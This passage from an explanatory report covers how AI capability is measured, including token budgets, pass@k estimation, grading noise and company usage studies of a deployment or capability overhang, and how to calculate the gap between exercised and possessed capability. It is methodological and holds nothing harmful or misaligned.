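Each model made ten runs at every task. In five runs, the feedback after each submission confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other five, the feedback showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the usual range to the study's limit.

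| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
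| HealthBench (hard set) | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the two large gains, the variation between models was almost as large as the average gain, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks partly reflect a high starting point. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

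On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. One possible reason is that a model can test code by running it but has no similar way to check medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the models may lack the knowledge, or that the grading or the scaffold may be at fault, so the plateau might not appear on medical questions in a different set-up.

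Resubmission raised success on every benchmark. The gain from the first answer to the best one was 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 when it was not. The larger figure is relevant only to people who can check answers to such questions. The HealthBench gain, most of which came within three submissions, may be partly an artefact of grading errors. The AI grader made large errors in both directions, and choosing the best of several scores tends to select one that an error has raised.

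The study also used two sets of earlier AISI runs. In the first, ten models attempted 71 short hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the limit. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the limit. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5, the older model, at a low level and Mythos Preview, the newer one, at a high level.

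Newer models mostly did better at large budgets because they solved more tasks and did so more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. A test with a low budget can therefore miss much of the improvement.

### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time the task takes a skilled person. The tokens needed grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling a task's length raised the number of tokens needed by roughly 60–100%. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

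Suppose a model needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, it fails every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is. A newer model that could handle ten-hour tasks at the same rate would fail the same tasks, so the two would appear to have similar time horizons. The cap lowers the estimate more for the better model and makes progress look slower than it is.

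AISI's results fit this. On its hacking challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14, using a success threshold of 80% rather than the usual 50%. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a horizon doubles every five months, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months.

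The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate probably extends beyond the range of the tasks. AISI knows that the 2.5-million cap understates ability, but still uses it to track progress because a constant cap keeps results comparable over time, and because recent models succeed too often without a cap for AISI to calculate a horizon.

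The safety research firm Lyptus Research had a similar result. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results, reports that rerunning the failures with 10 million tokens raised the horizon to 10.5 hours. Some of that rise may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

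### Deciding that the curve is flat

McFadyen and colleagues judge flatness by the last doubling of the budget. If y(B) is the score in percentage points at the largest budget B, the rate of improvement is

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the curve flat if g is below 1. A score that rises from 60.0 to 60.2 over the last doubling gives g = 0.7, which counts as flat, while a rise from 60 to 61 gives 3.3.

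This is a convention, and it is fragile when there are few tasks. Five runs on each of FrontierMath's 12 problems make 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points and makes g 5.5. On a benchmark that small, "flat" means only that no run succeeded during the last doubling. Evaluators should therefore report the number of late successes alongside g.

A curve can also flatten because runs end before using their full allowance. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) recommends reporting budget utilisation, the share of the allowance that the agent used. In AISI's study, 94% of FrontierMath runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 6% used all their tokens. After each submission, a prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. The flat part of such a curve shows that the model had stopped producing new answers in this scaffold, but it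 does not rule out further gains with another scaffold or other tools.

There is some evidence that performance really does plateau as models use more tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau in every release period it examined, but the number of tokens at which it began grew over time. A token limit that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

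AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. Each success is expensive at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and at very large ones because much of the money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. The rule is sensible for using a model economically but less suitable for finding the limit of its ability, because the model may go on solving new tasks after the cost per success starts to rise.

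Tests that use less computation can help compare models. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs of at most a million tokens each, while the full evaluation had 535 runs of up to 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs can't replace long ones for measuring how far a model can get.

### Many attempts: the pass@k estimator

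An evaluator can also use more computation to make more attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The evaluator does not know p, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates pass@k from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c succeed.

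Imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any k attempts chosen without looking at the results are k independent attempts, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The formula averages over all such choices, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

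Take a model that solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts. Pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 5%. For pass@10, the chance of drawing ten failures is

(95/100) × (94/99) × … × (86/91) ≈ 0.584

which makes pass@10 about 42%. Putting the observed 5% straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 40%, and this shortcut is too low on average. With a fair coin, the true chance of at least one head in two tosses is 75%. Someone who estimates p from two tosses and applies the shortcut gets 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether they see no heads, one or two, and the average is 62.5%.

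If a test samples only k attempts per problem, each problem scores either 0 or 1, which makes the result noisy. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least two to four times k. When that takes too much computation, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (*Few Trials, Many Metrics*, 2026) fit a distribution of success rates across all the problems and extrapolate from it. They still prefer direct counting whenever there are at least k attempts per problem.

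For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates pass@k for each problem and then averages the results. This average can't be calculated from the average pass@1 alone. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. If it solves every problem half the time, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9%.

### One long run or many short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each. At the study's budget limits, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, though noisy grading may again inflate the HealthBench figure. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the limit. Newer models gained less, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short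 runs than with one long one.

The likely reason is that a short run must still be long enough to finish. If a model never completes an attack in under 20 million tokens, any number of two-million-token attempts will fail. But when a single short answer can be right, starting over helps the model drop a bad first idea. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, found that repeated single answers solved more of 216 competitive programming problems than one long agent run did, on a budget of $2 per problem. Repeated single answers also beat three agent runs with a third of the money each.

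They also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a single answer costs 5 cents and is right 10% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The rule gives 2.1 for the single answer and 0.9 for the agent. Twenty single answers cost $1 and have an 88% chance of including at least one success, compared with the agent's 60%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that checking them is free. To estimate what a system can do, evaluators should try both long runs and repeated attempts, and report the better result.

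### Do many attempts measure luck?

On some tests, more attempts can raise a model's pass@k through luck alone. Random guessing on a question with four options has a pass@10 of 94%, which is why McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Grading errors also add up. If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad answers, the chance that ten bad attempts produce a false success is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰. The grader used for Humanity's Last Exam wrongly accepted 1 answer in 2,186 when checked against two stronger graders. That error rate would add about half a percentage point at ten attempts, far less than the observed gain of 19 points.

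Guessing is very unlikely to succeed on a long task. A model that guessed its way through the 32 steps of The Last Ones, with a 50% chance at each, would succeed about once in four billion attempts. A 5% success rate on such a task therefore reflects an ability, though an unreliable one. Evaluators can measure this unreliability by reporting pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass^10 of 35%.

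Whether an unreliable ability matters depends on whether someone can pick out the successes. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each of 164 problems. At least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but the program to which the model gave the highest average probability was correct for only 44.5%. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, but may not get ten independent attempts on a real network, since the first failure can alert its defenders. Pass@k is a suitable measure in that case only if the attacker can practise on a copy of the network.

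The other half of the objection is about cost. Kapoor and colleagues, whom METR quotes, mention a programming system, AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. A pass@k figure with a very large k has little practical use unless its cost is reported too. AISI's budgets are far less extreme. Its runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for The Last Ones, or $4 for each of the 20 hours a human expert would need.

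Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending on computation may rise. The model may be doing larger tasks, or it may need more computation for a task of the same size. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to human work. The evaluator can tell which is happening by dividing the cost of a success by what a person would charge for the same task.

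### Which budget for which decision

Developers and governments deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release need to know how it scores with a large computation budget, up to what the strongest attacker they are considering could spend. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic use with large amounts of computation. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a risk threshold. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, developers and governments should allow for a higher score than the one observed. They should also allow for falling computation prices, especially if the weights will be public for years.

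A company choosing a model for its own staff should compare models at the budget it intends to pay for. It can calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate. An attempt that costs $2 and works 40% of the time comes to $5 per success, while one that costs 50 cents and works 5% of the time comes to $10, not counting the cost of checking the failures. If nobody will check the answers, pass@1 or pass^k is more relevant than pass@k.

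People who track progress need to test every model at the same computation budgets, preferably several, because a single cap can change how fast progress appears to be. Estimating how much of its ability a model uses at work requires its score at a high budget, which measures possessed capability, and its score at the budget users actually use, which measures exercised capability.

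## Measuring what systems do in everyday use

Unlike in a test, where an evaluator sets the tasks and the token budget, millions of people set their own in everyday use, and there is usually no answer key. Estimates of exercised capability therefore rest on AI companies' records of how people use their products. In early 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each published a study of such records. Both companies concluded that people were using much less capability than the models had.

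### What to count

A company can count turns, sessions, tool calls or tasks, and the choice affects the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) bases many of its findings about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while at the peak one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. These rare turns make up a larger share of the work than of the turn count. If 999 turns took 45 seconds each and one took 45 minutes, the long one would account for 0.1% of turns but almost 6% of running time.

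A session is one continuous stretch of work with the agent, typically about four turns according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It is usually long enough for an evaluator to judge whether the user got what they wanted. Grouping requests into sessions requires records that show which ones belong together. Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code, its own product, but not reliably in its public API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude. For the API, it therefore counts single tool calls, such as editing a file or sending an email.

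Counting tool calls gives extra weight to agents that make many of them. If one coding agent made 500 calls and ten email agents made five each, coding would account for 91% of the calls but only 9% of the agents. Nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, but the share of agents doing such work may well be smaller.

Economists often count tasks, using lists of what each occupation involves. This lets them compare the tasks people give to AI with the tasks in a job, but someone has to match each conversation to an entry on the list.

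### Classifying records that nobody reads

To protect privacy, companies use AI models rather than staff to read users' conversations. Anthropic says its tool, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), condenses conversations into abstract descriptions and groups similar ones into topics. To get numerical measures, the company has Claude answer set questions about each anonymised transcript. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report lists questions about how much autonomy the user gave Claude, how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded.

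Anthropic can check some of the classifier's answers against telemetry, the data Claude Code records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions the classifier labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in the telemetry. Anthropic has no such check for judgements like "the user was an expert" or "the agent acted independently". Autonomy scores in the API data run from 1 to 10, and Anthropic recommends using them to compare actions rather than reading much into any single score.

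When Anthropic checked the classifier by hand, it was nearly always right when it labeled a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop is therefore an upper bound, though an employee may review an agent's work afterwards in a way that leaves no trace in the API records. The classifier also can't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations.

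Privacy protection also biases the results against rare uses. Anthropic drops any group of actions that comes from too few customers or contains too few tool calls, so an unusual use of Claude by only a handful of customers won't appear. Such a study therefore can't show that nobody uses an ability, and anyone looking for rarely used abilities has to inspect individual runs.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

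The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

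Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this requirement off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check every step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from differences between people who keep using the tool and people who stop, rather than from experience.

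The agent ended many turns itself. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. A turn can therefore be short because the agent lacked credentials or the user left out context.

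On the API, humans were less involved in harder work. The classifier found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals and 67% for the most complex. One reason may be that nobody can practically approve each of several hundred steps.

Anthropic also looked at how its own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

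### From a smooth trend to a deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The main argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new model if autonomy depended only on what models can do. Other things must therefore have contributed, such as users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code. And if a model's turns can get longer without any change to the model, it must already have been capable of longer ones.

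The last step holds only if the model stays the same, but the trend combines turns from different models. Users may take weeks to switch to a new model, so even a gain due entirely to capability could look gradual. Product improvements also change the deployed system. In September, the model may have been capable of a 45-minute turn that Claude Code could not yet support. The argument is good evidence that capability was not the only influence on how long turns lasted, but weaker evidence that a large ability was going unused.

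The figures on Anthropic's staff may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model improved. The company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and people have good reason to intervene less when they have a better model. One would expect more success and fewer interventions even if use had kept pace with capability and there were no overhang.

An outside dataset also casts doubt on the smoothness. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, uses Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026, collected from customers of Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams' work. The median turn lasted a minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. With the newer Opus 4.7, it climbed above 150 minutes soon after people began using the model, then settled near 90. Users seem to have tested how far the new model would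 go, then returned to roughly their old habits. The 94 minutes are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 45, because Jellyfish counts all the time between human inputs as a turn, including idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Later studies by Anthropic compare how people use the same model in different products, which is a better test than the trend. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 scores the autonomy users gave Claude from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points more than conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained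 a single human prompt. Among conversations with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, the difference was still 0.26 points. So a model that works quite independently in one product works less independently in another, which is what an overhang would look like. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and the difference may partly reflect people who like to delegate choosing Claude Code.

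Average autonomy has also changed little as models have improved. Anthropic's Economic Index report of March 2026 compares November 2025, just before the release of Opus 4.5, with the week in February 2026 when Opus 4.6 was released. The average score rose only from 3.38 to 3.41, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the findings, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Users may have been slow to take advantage of the new models, or most of what they wanted done may not have required more autonomy.

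How much the agent does also depends on the user. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had a classifier list the important decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A prompt from a user the classifier rated a novice at the task led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present. Anthropic calls these a substantial share of activity, and agents presumably have the most autonomy in them.

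### Why 42 minutes and five hours do not make a ratio

When Anthropic published its February study, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn at that point lasted about 42 minutes. That is about 15% of the time horizon, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the most ambitious users draw on only 15% of what the model can do.

But the five hours are human working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's running time. If the agent works three times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about two hours of human work. If it works ten times as fast, the turn covers seven hours, which exceeds the horizon, and the apparent gap disappears. Speeding up a model also lowers the ratio. Anthropic offers a mode in which Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 42-minute turn to about 17 minutes without reducing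 the work done.

The conditions also differ. METR's agents work alone on self-contained tasks with no real-world consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it. METR's figure is tied to a success rate, while Anthropic's is the length of an unusually long turn, whether or not it succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, but argues that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

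In a note on how people misread time horizons, one of the original METR paper's main authors warns against treating them as running times. This mistake is common even among people who know the field. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. The author also stresses how imprecise time horizons are. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

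A fair comparison would measure the tasks people assign in everyday use as METR does, by how long they take a person. Anthropic's index includes Claude's estimates of these times, and Business Data Solutions reports that they averaged 184 minutes in February 2026. But a model's estimates are weaker evidence than METR's timings of people, and an average across all conversations is a poor measure of the hardest work people delegate.

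### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI estimated this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and called the measure "thinking capabilities". It compared only people on ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, so that everyone had access to the same models and tools. A user at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a typical power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

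Power users also used almost three times as much thinking per message. So roughly a factor of three came from more thinking per message, and the remaining factor of a little over two came from sending more messages. On average, OpenAI's employees used 15 times as much thinking as the typical Plus user, and more than five times as much per message.

These figures compare people with other people, not with what the models can do. If every user tripled their use, the ratio would still be seven. If the heaviest users cancelled their subscriptions, it would fall even if nobody else changed their habits. If OpenAI released a much better model and people used it the same way as the old one, the overhang would grow by OpenAI's definition, but the ratio would stay the same. OpenAI accepts that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most the tools can do, but considers the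 estimate conservative because it leaves out the most advanced subscribers and abilities available only through the API.

The number of reasoning tokens measures how much computation a model used, but not how much the user benefited. A model generally uses more on a harder question, so the count gives some indication of difficulty. But a model can also use more because it pursued an approach that didn't work, and someone who asks for a recipe loses nothing if the model answers immediately. Anthropic's June index report, which counts all tokens rather than only reasoning tokens, found that conversations about building apps used more than three times the median number, and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Conversations tended to use more tokens when the work is normally done by a higher-paid occupation, but there were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times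 as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A low count may only mean that the user's question had a short answer.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. As OpenAI points out, $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually keen.

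Features that people have never tried are more direct evidence of unused abilities. Among paying ChatGPT Enterprise users active in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, even though they had access to these tools. Some may have had no work that called for them.

OpenAI has since reported that its own researchers used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. This shows how heavily people can use agents when they know the models well and have ready access to computation. Like a token count, though, the figure measures effort and not results.

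### Tasks in theory and tasks in use

A labour-market study that Anthropic published in March 2026 compares the tasks AI could help with and the tasks for which people use it. For the first, it relies on ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would also take additional software, and 0 otherwise. For the second, Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure:

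1. Take the tasks of about 800 US occupations from O*NET, a public database.
2. Count a task as covered if AI could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude.
3. Give full weight to tasks that people hand over entirely and half weight to those they do together with Claude.
4. Average the results for each occupation according to how much time its workers spend on each task.

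In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical measure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of US workers were in jobs with no coverage, such as cooks and lifeguards. The theoretical ratings seem to identify the right tasks, since 97% of the tasks Anthropic observed in use fell into categories rated as feasible.

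The 61-point gap depends on how observed exposure is calculated as well as on how much people use AI. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be only 50%, because this kind of use gets half weight. The measure also excludes other companies' models, so programmers who prefer ChatGPT make the gap look larger. But the method also makes the gap look smaller by counting a task as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation still do it by hand.

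The theoretical side is just as uncertain. The ratings date from early 2023, when models could do far less, so they probably leave out tasks that AI can now speed up. They are also judgements about what should be possible, not test results. "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has the top rating, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. A model may well be able to draft the paperwork, but the law usually requires a qualified person to authorise a prescription. Anthropic's reasons why use may lag include legal constraints, the limits of the models, the need for particular software and the time people need to check the output.

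Asking workers is one way to narrow the range. Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and linked it to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. They said that AI could do a larger share of their work on its own than observed exposure suggested, but a smaller share than the theoretical ratings did. The survey covered only Claude users and left out infrequent ones, so the general public might give lower figures. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that depends on judgement and knowledge of context.

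### Good reasons not to use an ability

An ability that works most of the time may not be worth using. Suppose an agent does an hour-long task correctly 90% of the time, and each unnoticed mistake takes 12 hours to fix. Delegating the task saves 60 minutes but adds an average of 72 minutes of repairs. At 98% reliability, repairs average about 14 minutes, so delegating saves time overall. The METR note, discussing time horizons, likewise says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. A model with a five-hour horizon at 50% may be of very little use for such tasks, and people have good reason to keep doing them themselves.

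Benchmarks can also exaggerate what a model could do in a particular job. METR's tasks are mostly well defined and require no knowledge of a specific company's code. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If models are that much less capable at a kind of work, even low use may be close to the limit of what they can do.

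Early users' experience gives some support to caution. Fortune (2026) reported in February that people who tried to keep agents running around the clock found the agents' autonomy fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 15% of sessions rated novice reached verified success, compared with 28–33% of those rated intermediate or above. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices who delegate little may therefore be right to do so, although the gap also suggests that they could get more from the same model if they learned to direct it.

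People can remain cautious about AI systems after the reasons for caution have gone. METR found that AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up considerably. A developer who gave up on these tools in early 2025 made a sensible decision then, but may now be missing out on useful help. AI output is also easier to check in software than in many other fields, since one can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where verifying an answer can take a lot of effort.

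The companies that report an overhang also profit from closing it, which gives them a reason to treat low use as a problem with users rather than with the product. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft began to argue at about the same time that users, not models, were holding AI back. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo made closing the gap OpenAI's goal for the year and predicted that the company that did so with useful products would lead in AI. OpenAI's study also presents the company's programmes for governments. This incentive doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic published several that fit its case poorly, including the fall in the longest turns after mid-January.

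Outsiders have had little opportunity to check what AI systems do in everyday use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that researchers must usually choose between analyses by AI companies, which often address the companies' own questions, and public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three groups (teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, according to an appendix by Anthropic) design their own studies of Claude use. The groups did their own analysis, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregate results.

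## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

An evaluator who has a score for exercised capability and another for possessed capability can calculate the gap between them in several ways. These methods can give very different impressions of the same two scores.

In this example, a model takes a test of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. With a plain prompt and a limit of 1,000 tokens per question, it answers 110 correctly, or 55%. With a better prompt, a Python interpreter and 20,000 tokens per question, it answers 170 correctly, or 85%. The evaluator developed the better set-up on 600 other questions. In the formulas below, E is exercised capability (0.55) and P is possessed capability (0.85).

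### What the two scores must have in common

Both scores must come from the same version of the model, since otherwise the gap would include the effect of any update between the two runs. They must also come from the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of comparing a candidate who scored 50% on this year's exam with one who scored 60% on last year's, which may have had easier questions. Using the same tasks is hard when E describes actual use, because the evaluator would have to sample real tasks, grade what users got, and rerun those tasks with elicitation.

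The scoring has to match too, as in any comparison of models. But prompts and settings differ on purpose in a gap measurement, so each score needs a stated budget. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

Finally, both sides of the comparison must use the same unit. For instance, dividing an agent's running time by the time a human takes to do the task does not give a meaningful share.

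### Differences, shares and odds

The simplest measure is the difference, P − E. In the example it is 30 percentage points, or 60 questions.

The exercised share is E/P, which is 0.55/0.85, or 0.65. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, so this does not mean that the model uses 65% of its ability. A program that picked options at random would score about 25% and have a share of 0.29 without exercising any ability.

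To correct for this, suppose that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. If it knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses correctly at rate g, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g). With g = 0.25, the model knows 40% of the answers by default and 80% after elicitation. Dividing one by the other cancels the 1 − g, which leaves the chance-corrected share:

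(E − g) / (P − g) = (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.50

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also relies on this strong knows-or-guesses assumption, with the chance rate set by the number of options. If the model can always rule out two wrong options, it guesses correctly half the time, and the share falls to 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. If the model declines to answer, it gets no lucky guesses, so taking 25 points off its score to correct for them subtracts too much. An evaluator can check for both problems by asking some of the questions without the options and counting refusals separately.

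The difference in log-odds starts from the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p):

ln[P/(1 − P)] − ln[E/(1 − E)] = 1.73 − 0.20 = 1.53

Elicitation has multiplied the odds by e^1.53, or about 4.6. In the simplest form of item response theory, a rise of 1.53 in a system's ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by this same factor on every question, however hard. The measure is therefore useful for comparing gaps on tests of different difficulty.

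The table shows all four measures for the example and three other cases. In the last case, the evaluator has added 800 easy questions that the model always gets right.

| Case | E | P | Difference (points) | Exercised share | Chance-corrected share | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 55% | 85% | 30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.53 |
| Near the floor | 26% | 30% | 4 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
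| Near the ceiling | 98% | 99.5% | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| 800 easy questions added | 91% | 97% | 6 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

When both scores are near chance, they mostly reflect guessing, but the raw share makes the model look as if it is using nearly all its ability. The chance-corrected share is more sensible but is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Two more correct answers in the default condition would double it from 0.20 to 0.40, and a default score below the 25% expected from guessing would make it negative.

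Near the ceiling, a difference of only three questions out of 200 produces a log-odds difference almost as large as the one in the example. If the model also got right the one question it still missed, the log-odds difference would be infinite. Such a large difference can be meaningful, because cutting errors from 2% to 0.5% matters a great deal to someone who needs a reliable system. But a few errors in the answer key could account for all three questions.

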